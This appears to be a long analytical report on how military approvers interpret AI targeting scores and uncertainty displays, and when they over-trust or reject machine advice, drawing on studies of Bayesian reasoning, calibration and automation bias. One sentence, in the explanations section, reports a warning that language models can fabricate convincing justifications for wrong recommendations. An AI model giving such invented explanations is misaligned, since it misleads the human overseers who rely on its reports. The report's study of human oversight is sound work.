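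Psychologists usually test how people understand probabilities with short written problems. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives an example in which 0.01 percent of a population are addicted to heroin. All of the addicts have fresh needle marks, and so do 0.19 percent of everyone else. Only about 5 percent of the people with needle marks are addicts, which surprises most readers. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which just 4 percent of participants solved problems of this kind when the information was given as percentages.

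*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which 160 gynaecologists had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. Only 21 percent got it right.

Professionals can also start from the wrong base rate. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors estimated how likely patients were to have various diseases before any test. Their median estimate was 10 percent for breast cancer, when the evidence supported 0.2 percent, and 5 percent for cervical cancer, when the evidence supported 0.01 percent. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that trainee doctors, fully trained doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States all overestimated the probability of disease in common primary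 care cases, both before and after testing.

An approver can make this second mistake even when the arithmetic is correct. With the village detector, someone who believes that 10 percent of vehicles are launchers will correctly calculate that a flag is right 67 percent of the time. If the real share is 0.2 percent, a flag is right about 3.5 percent of the time. The approver needs an intelligence officer who can defend an estimate of how many launchers there are, because teaching the formula doesn't correct a wrong estimate.

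### Counts instead of percentages

Natural frequencies are counts that keep the base rate in view. The village example used them, so a reader can see without a formula that, with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, 18 of the 67 flags were right. Counts such as "90 out of 100 launchers and 5 out of 100 other vehicles" are not natural frequencies, because they leave out how rare launchers are.

| People tested | Right with percentages | Right with natural frequencies |
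|---|---|---|
| Participants in the pooled studies | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students, average of four tasks | 7% | 45% |
| 160 gynaecologists, before and after training | 21% | 87% |

The medical students' results come from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. On the task where counts helped most, the share of right answers rose from 1 to 59 percent. The gynaecologists' result is not directly comparable because they had learned to translate percentages into counts themselves, and the teaching may explain some of their improvement.

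Counts help, but in the pooled studies about three-quarters of the people given them still failed. Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working and found that many had converted the counts back into percentages and then gone wrong in the harder calculation. They suspect that participants converted the counts partly because pupils learn at school to treat percentages as the proper way to do such problems.

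A more recent review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), puts less weight on the format. Fenwick and colleagues report that accuracy with counts is typically 20 to 50 percent, and that training, pictures and skill with numbers also improve accuracy. They argue that people can become good at these problems in either format. This is plausible, but their evidence that mathematically trained people do well even with difficult percentage problems comes from their own unpublished manuscript.

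Diagrams seem to help only when they present numbers in the right form. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* found that tree diagrams helped when they contained counts but not when they contained probabilities.

There is less evidence about people who do intelligence work. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar problems before and immediately after brief instruction. Their probabilities became more coherent, meaning that they came closer to adding up properly and fitting Bayes's theorem, but coherent probabilities can still be wrong if they start from a bad base rate. Experience may also reduce the benefit of counts. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which counts helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers, and commanders may have more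 in common with the managers.

A computer can divide 18 by 67 during an operation, so none of this is a good reason to make the approver do it. The approver does need to understand the result well enough to ask where the figure of 20 launchers in 1,000 came from, and to object if that figure is out of date.

The approver should also ask whether a natural frequency is a count or an estimate. As Weber and colleagues point out, it can come from observed cases or from what someone expects in the long run. "18 of 67 flagged vehicles were launchers" might mean that troops inspected 67 vehicles, or that an engineer multiplied percentages from a test range. The wording is the same either way, which makes the engineer's estimate look like a record of observed cases.

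### What people mean by "likely"

Staff officers often replace numerical probabilities with words. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem with this in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

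American intelligence agencies have since tied such words to numbers. Under their analytic standards, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. This helps readers who know the standard, but it loses information. The three men on the trail would be "likely" hostile at either 59 or 79 percent. If a wrong strike did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold for striking would be 75 percent, so "likely" would cover both a case for holding fire and a case for firing.

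General advice to software designers can make this worse. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of guidance, warns that displaying a confidence value doesn't necessarily help people understand it. It recommends familiar concepts, categories in words or, where possible, suggestions for action. That suits low-stakes software such as restaurant recommendations, but if a targeting screen shows "engage" instead of 0.92, somebody has already judged how much harm a mistake would do, and the approver may not know who.

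### Friedman's study of national security officials

The problems about mammograms and launchers supply the probabilities, but officials often have to estimate their own. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) measured how well they do this. He surveyed 1,894 officials at four advanced military education programmes between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73 percent were serving in the military. Each official judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This gave Friedman 63,130 estimates.

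The officials were very overconfident. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time (the article's introduction gives 58). When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

| Stated probability | True: officials | True: online workers | True: volunteer forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
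| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The online workers are the fairer comparison because they took the same survey as one group of officials, and the officials' careers seem to have given them little advantage over these workers. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. They answered different questions, so some of their lead may come from having easier ones.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than 0.250. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

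People tended to overestimate the probability that a statement they were shown was true. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave each person one of two opposite versions, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100 percent or slightly less, but they added up to 110 percent. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a proposed statement is true than why it is false. Software that prompts an officer to confirm "launcher" may therefore get more agreement than the image justifies. Friedman advises considering several possibilities together.

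Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time.

Brief training helped a little. Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation, with a chart, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent about two minutes on it and averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't see it (lower is better). That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. About 91 percent of the improvement came from being more cautious, rather than from getting better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so it isn't known whether the effect lasted.

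These figures do not apply directly to an approver, because the officials answered quickly from general knowledge and none of them was reading a machine's score. People doing careful work can instead be underconfident, as Canadian intelligence analysts were in an analysis of 1,514 forecasts that Friedman cites. He advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. That is reasonable for a colleague's hunch, but an officer who cut every machine score to 60 percent would discount a well-tested 95 percent as heavily as a badly tested one. The software's own record is a better basis for correcting its scores.

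### Ways to show doubt on a screen

A designer could present the doubt about the vehicle under the net in at least five forms.

| Form | What the screen might show | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 27 percent | The approver can compare it with a threshold | It doesn't show what the percentage is of |
| Count | 18 of 67 such flags were launchers | The size of the record | It may be a calculation that looks like a record |
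| Word | Unlikely | Quick to read | It covers a wide band, and readers differ |
| Range | 15 to 49 percent | Doubt about the base rate | Readers may treat the ends as firm limits |
| Set of identities | Launcher, crane or lorry | The alternatives | It doesn't show which is most likely |

A range is most useful for deciding whether to wait for more evidence. If the soldier's 59 percent came with a range of 55 to 63, more of the same evidence would probably not change his mind. A range of 20 to 90 would suggest that another look could resolve the uncertainty. But even experts often misunderstand ranges shown as simple error bars, according to research cited in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024).

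The software produces a set of identities by listing every label it can't rule out. Engineers can set the cut-off for ruling out a label so that the list contains the right answer for, say, 95 percent of test images. The approver can see from a long list that the identification is uncertain, and the list may counter the habit of agreeing with a single suggestion. But the 95 percent is an average over the test images. The rate can be much lower for a rare type of launcher, and it may not hold in a new place.

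Experiments with military displays suggest that the format used to show uncertainty often matters less than one might expect. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, people could correctly rank blurred or blended icons by how uncertain a radar contact's identity was. *Displaying uncertainty* found few differences in performance between formats, although people did better when the information was more specific.

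Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, had people play a missile defence game in which they decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city. The objects were either missiles or harmless birds and planes. Some icons became more transparent as the identification became less certain, and some showed the probability as a number. Players did best when they could switch between displays, and adding numbers made little difference. But when they could see probabilities in either form, they fired earlier and at objects that were less likely to be missiles. That may be a good way to protect a city in a game, but it would put more airliners at risk if a real missile battery did the same.

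Gardony and colleagues tested soldiers in virtual reality. Each soldier had to judge whether a figure in camouflage walking towards them down a street was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The researchers made some figures ambiguous by blending the two sides' camouflage patterns. Every figure had a box around it, and in some trials a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy. This estimate became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers expected the displays to reduce mistakes, and the dots to work best.

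There was little evidence that the dots or the bar changed the overall error rate, but they did seem to make "enemy" calls less reliable for distant figures whose camouflage was unambiguous. With only the box, the soldiers were careful about whom they called an enemy, and about 18 percent of their "enemy" calls on these figures were wrong, against 38 percent of their "friendly" calls. With the dots, 33 percent of "enemy" calls and 37 percent of "friendly" calls were wrong. With the bar, both rates were 39 percent.

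Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers relied more on the display when they couldn't see the figure well, which is when the display was least accurate. But the evidence is weak. They analysed only 29 soldiers, and the plausible ranges for the 18 and the 33 percent overlap. The published range for the bar's "enemy" calls is 1 to 22 percent, which doesn't contain the estimate of 39, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. The result is a reason to test such displays for wrong "enemy" calls, not only for total errors.

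The layout of a display can matter more than the form of the number. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways to show uncertain target identities on a tactical map. Users understood the situation better when labels always showed the probabilities than when they had to hover over a dot to see them. The test involved few users and only these two designs.

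*The Impact of Information Displays on Decision Making* (Shevlin, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which about 100 online workers searched a grid for four hidden missile launchers. Their scouts' reports appeared either as map symbols for "none", "possible" and "confirmed" or as a written list. People with the map found 2.35 launchers on average, compared with 1.48 for people with the list. The paper also claims that the list made people more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's confidence in their answers was a poor guide to how many launchers they had found.

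Studies disagree on whether showing a confidence score helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that it improved people's performance, though some were unsure whether to trust the score. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low scores made people trust the software less and take longer, and their performance was slightly worse. The effect of a score probably depends on whether it is low when the software is wrong, so a display can't be judged separately from the model that produces the score.

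### Understanding under stress

Friedman argues that people short of time have to rely on their intuitions, which amplifies their biases. That is likely, but none of these experiments tested people in combat. Friedman's officials were in a classroom, the participants in the launcher-hunting experiment were at home, and the simulation behind the tactical map paused while users answered questions. The experiments therefore can't show whether counts would be more valuable under fire because they need less arithmetic, or whether frightened people would ignore them along with every other number.

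Gardony and colleagues came closest to the conditions of a firefight. They awarded points to encourage speed, and soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average. But nobody was in danger, and the researchers discarded 16 blocks of trials (a block was usually one soldier's turn with one display) because eye tracking suggested that the soldier was drowsy. That was a reasonable way to get clean data, but drowsy soldiers will use these displays too. A harder test would keep tired crews in the experiment and change the share of real targets halfway through, without changing the scores on the screen, to see whether soldiers who had been told of the change acted on it.

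## When people follow or reject machine advice

An approver who understands a score still has to decide whether to act on it. Armed forces give a person that decision partly to stop the machine's mistakes, but review reduces errors only if the reviewer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The reviewers in this table are hypothetical.

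| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Careful | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 850 | 4.7% |
| Hasty | 10 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 981 | 9.2% |
| Suspicious of everything | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 400 | 10% |

The careful reviewer cuts the share of errors among approved recommendations by more than half, but also rejects 90 good recommendations. The hasty reviewer hardly improves on no review. The suspicious reviewer stops as many wrong recommendations as the careful one, but she rejects right and wrong ones at the same rate, so those she approves are no more reliable than they would be without review. Rejecting 60 percent of the recommendations at random would give the same result.

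If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, w the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects and r the share of right ones the reviewer rejects, then:

Wrong share of approvals = e(1 − w) ÷ [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

This is lower than e only if w is greater than r. To find out whether a reviewer helps, researchers have to measure both rates, and most experiments on military advice have not done this well.

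### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting the label "launcher" for a farm lorry, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software didn't flag it.

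Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting machine advice that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) considers other possible causes, including a wish to stay in control and moral or emotional qualms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates people who think an algorithm is less able from people who dislike using one. In an armed force, good test results might persuade someone who doubts an algorithm's ability but would do little for someone who objects to a machine's involvement on principle.

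Whether a reviewer's behavior counts as automation bias or aversion depends on how accurate the machine is. Accepting every recommendation is a mistake if a tenth of them are wrong and the reviewer could have caught most of those, but may be sensible if the machine is nearly always right and the reviewer is not. Automation bias appears in accounts of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and aversion appears, less convincingly, in accounts of the Vincennes shootdown.

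Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stop looking for mistakes they rarely see. The better aid may still be safer. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches none of them, 1 percent of approvals are wrong, which is a lower error rate than the careful reviewer had with the weaker software.

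### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military advice, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (1,000 in each), including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's shape with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

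After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with some of the aircraft's features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a "team member" suggested an identification after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change that answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

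Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They followed the well-trained human analyst most often, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, while those who had got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on how much people already knew about AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated how often people at each point on the index would switch their answers after AI advice. The rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent, and then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading,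 complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rise from 20 to 25 percent shows that people relied on the AI more, but they may have been right to. For people who had done poorly in practice, an appendix to the study separates the switches that corrected a wrong answer from those that spoiled a right one. As AI background increased, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. So people who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better when to follow its advice.

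Few participants were near the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The 16 percent figure is therefore mostly the statistical model's estimate for a kind of person who was rare in the survey.

Participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser, so much of the switching may have been sensible. An analyst who has spent years looking at aircraft has more reason to trust her own first answer.

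### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

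| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model and appears to contradict the second because their percentages are shares of different sets of rounds. The 516 rounds seem to be all the easier rounds in which a cadet received AI advice, right or wrong, since 236 cadets doing five rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, comes to about 519. If the advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, including the other half, where there was no wrong advice to follow, roughly halves the rate. The model uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across the two groups, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and participants'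 views and knowledge of AI. Its figures are the better guide to what people do when the machine is wrong. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, don't overlap.

These figures probably understate the problem. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the participant had no reason to switch, so the round was counted as not following the advice. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians), wrong advice misled about 11 percent of the cadets and 35 percent of the civilians who started with the right answer. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

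The same problem makes the figures for rejecting right advice nearly useless. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean they turned down almost nine right recommendations in ten. It is much more likely that most of these cadets had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But they acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, which makes it a poor basis for any conclusion about aversion.

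The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested, in 8.5 percent of rounds compared with 4.6 percent when it had not. The corresponding rates for the civilians were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets. A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. Giving more weight to a tested system is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable.

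### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, including what they learn about AI, made them less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. The experiment can't show that, because the researchers didn't train some cadets and compare them with others left untrained.

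Cadets differ from civilians in many ways unrelated to their courses. They chose a military career and the academy selected them. Fewer than half of the 529 invited took part, for a very small number of course points, and they may have been the keener ones. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, and someone who can see that the wing tip is the wrong shape doesn't need advice to reject a wrong identification. The model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the cadets' advantage.

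The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They are right about recognising aircraft but less convincing about AI, because between the surveys millions of people, especially students, began using chatbots and found out that an AI can be fluent and wrong. Young civilians tested in 2025 might have been warier of AI advice too.

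The model also provides no evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often because they knew more about AI. Cadets had a much higher average score for AI background than civilians (0.41 against 0.25), but after controlling for group, people with more background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The model included only a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. Still, if lessons about AI protected the cadets, one would expect some sign that better-informed people made fewer errors. General decision-making habits, skill at the task or motivation could explain the gap just as well. The academy could test whether AI lessons help by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course first, then testing all of them before the rest take it.

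The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because every participant had to look at every aircraft and answer before any advice arrived. These errors may be more serious in targeting, where software searches far more imagery than people can. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied them using a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students with only their instruments did, though nobody knows whether the cadets would have done better.

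### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to a real targeting approval than the aircraft identification survey, whose scenario put no lives at risk. It used a replica of an AI decision support system that the Israeli military uses for targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

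In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and one of the study's researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars repeat their warnings about rubber-stamping so often that the warnings could become accepted wisdom before anyone has tested them, although he adds that his own is a single study with clear limitations.

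His complaint about the legal literature is fair, but it is less clear whether he and his colleagues found algorithm aversion. The comparison he describes is between sources of information, not between right and wrong recommendations. If an intelligence officer is more reliable than the software, or can answer questions about where the information came from, an approver should trust the officer more. The law of armed conflict also demands extra caution before a strike that may kill many civilians. Without a comparison of right and wrong recommendations, the study also can't rule out automation bias in the sense that matters for review. Participants could have approved fewer of the machine's strikes and still have let through most of the wrong ones, like the suspicious reviewer at the start.

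The gap closed when people had more information, which suggests, in Antoniou's terms, that they doubted the software's ability more than they disliked using it. According to a commenter on Schneier's page who had read the paper, men, people with conservative politics and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the same written review process could be strict in one unit and lax in another.

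The cadets hardly distinguished between human and machine advisers, while the Israelis did. The stakes could explain this difference, but so could the participants, the countries or the war in Gaza. Unlike the cadets, many of the Israeli personnel had probably had recent experience of such systems, or at least heard about them. It is also unclear how well an experiment predicts what people do during a campaign, where approvals have taken only seconds, according to press reports.

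### What officers say they trust

Surveys of officers also point to caution. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, used a conjoint experiment to ask officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI. In this kind of experiment, each officer sees descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, and the researcher works out which features change the answers. The method is useful because people asked directly what matters to them may not know, or may give the answer they think they should.

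For *Trust but verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko (2024) asked officers to consider a hypothetical war between the United States and an adversary of similar strength. He varied nine attributes covering how forces would use the technology, for what outcomes and with what oversight. The officers questioned the merits of teaming up with machines, and their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it would be and how it was regulated. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) draws on an October 2023 survey about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. Technical, operational and oversight considerations again all mattered.

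These officers are a better guide to future commanders than members of the public are, and their answers suggest that they consider conditions before AI as such. But the surveys recorded what officers said they would trust, without showing them an actual recommendation. Stated trust may not predict behaviour well. Among the cadets and civilians, people with more favourable views of AI were not measurably more likely to follow its wrong advice. The officers also answered in 2023, before the American military used AI heavily in its war against Iran, which could have raised or lowered their trust.

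### Where medicine agrees

Doctors have worked with machine advice for longer, and experiments on them have found both mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. Experience made readers much less likely to be misled, but wrong advice still misled experts on the kind of images they grade every day.

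In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists reading chest X-rays the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions did not make the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

The form of the advice may partly explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished grade they could copy, while Agarwal's saw probabilities they had to combine with their own opinion. A targeting display that shows the label "launcher" is more like the grade, and one that shows 0.87 is more like the probabilities. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but they show that doctors don't consistently trust AI too much or too little.

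The mammography results conflict with the low rates of automation bias among the cadets. This may be partly because the cadets had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they worked. Most targeting software also shows its label first, so the West Point figures may understate automation bias among analysts who use it.

### Explanations

An obvious remedy is to have the software show its reasons, as the Israeli study did. The same commenter on Schneier's page says the added detail was three points of source data for each strike. Participants then treated the machine's information much as they treated an officer's. This is an improvement only if they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, rather than just more willing to approve them. The abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but greater willingness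 to approve the machine's recommendations would also have made them treat the two sources more alike.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, though the difference between those two figures could be chance. Clinicians mostly failed to notice that something was wrong with the biased model, even though the explanations should have allowed them to.

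CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. When an image classifier highlights the wrong part of a picture, users can see evidence of its mistake, but a language model's explanation of why a lorry is probably a launcher may read just as well when it is false.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. So an explanation is most useful when it gives the approver something to check. An analyst can check "parked beside a fuel lorry at 14:10" against a particular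 image, but "similar to known launchers" is hard to check. But the analyst can check only the evidence the software displays, and may not find out about a report it left out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the machine's label until the analyst has recorded her own. This can help because the unit can then re-examine the cases where the two labels differ. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles and is right about 900, and an analyst working alone is right about 80 percent. If there are only two possible labels and the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's, the two will agree on 740 vehicles and disagree on 260. Only 20 of the 740 shared labels are wrong, or 2.7 percent. The 260 disagreements contain 80 of the software's 100 mistakes, so a unit that has time to re-examine about a quarter of its cases could find most of the software's mistakes.

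The gain comes entirely from what happens after the analyst and the software disagree. If the analyst always keeps her own label, accuracy is 80 percent, which is lower than the software achieves alone. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a similar tendency among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion.

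The hasty reviewer rejected 10 percent of wrong recommendations and 1 percent of right ones. If deciding first made her reject 20 percentage points more of each, the wrong share of her approvals would fall only from 9.2 to 9.0 percent, and she would reject 180 more good recommendations. Sending disagreements to a second person would avoid this, but that person must not know which label came from the machine, or the original problem comes back.

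Another argument for having people decide first is that it keeps them in practice. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly making judgments. They argue that officers who routinely defer to AI may gradually become worse at seeing what is morally important in a situation, even if the AI's recommendations are good. They offer no data, and an officer could also learn from working with a good system. They add that someone who habitually ignores useful tools may lack prudence too. One way to avoid both habits is for officers to record their own judgment and then compare it with the machine's, provided somebody later tells them which was right.

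### Forced checks

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this. They asked people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

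Replacing ingredients differs greatly from approving strikes, and dislike of the checks may matter more in a headquarters than in an online study. Staff who find a check annoying will look for ways around it. If they must type a reason to unlock the approval button, someone will soon paste the same sentence every time. A better version would require the approver to name a piece of evidence that did not come from the software, such as a patrol's report or an intercepted call. That is harder to fake, and it addresses the problem of several reports repeating one image. Nobody seems to have tested this version on military approvers in a study that recorded which recommendations were wrong.

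Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* argues that when time is short, information is incomplete and decisions are irreversible, a person's last-minute override is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors. The argument is persuasive for mistakes that designers could have prevented, such as leaving civilian cranes out of the training data. It is less persuasive for facts that nobody could have known when the system was built, such as a family moving into a building that morning. A forced check can catch those, but only if the approver has a source that would show them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did make a check, but it depended on a transponder that was broken.

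## Approving targets at high volume and speed

An approver needs time to look for evidence that did not come from the software, and a longer list of targets leaves less time for each. If a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift, they have 14,400 minutes a day between them. That is 14.4 minutes per target if the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 2.9 minutes if it proposes 5,000.

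The staffing is an assumption and does not describe any real headquarters. The calculation overstates the time available for each target because it leaves out meals, handovers and meetings. If two people have to review each target separately, that time halves. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a proper check of recent images and other records takes half an hour.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
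|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 209 |

A real staff would spend more time on the harder targets. With 5,000 targets, the 20 reviewers could spend one minute on each of the 4,500 that look easy and nearly 20 minutes on each of the other 500. This works only if the sorting is good. When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong assessment, the target looks easy and gets one minute.

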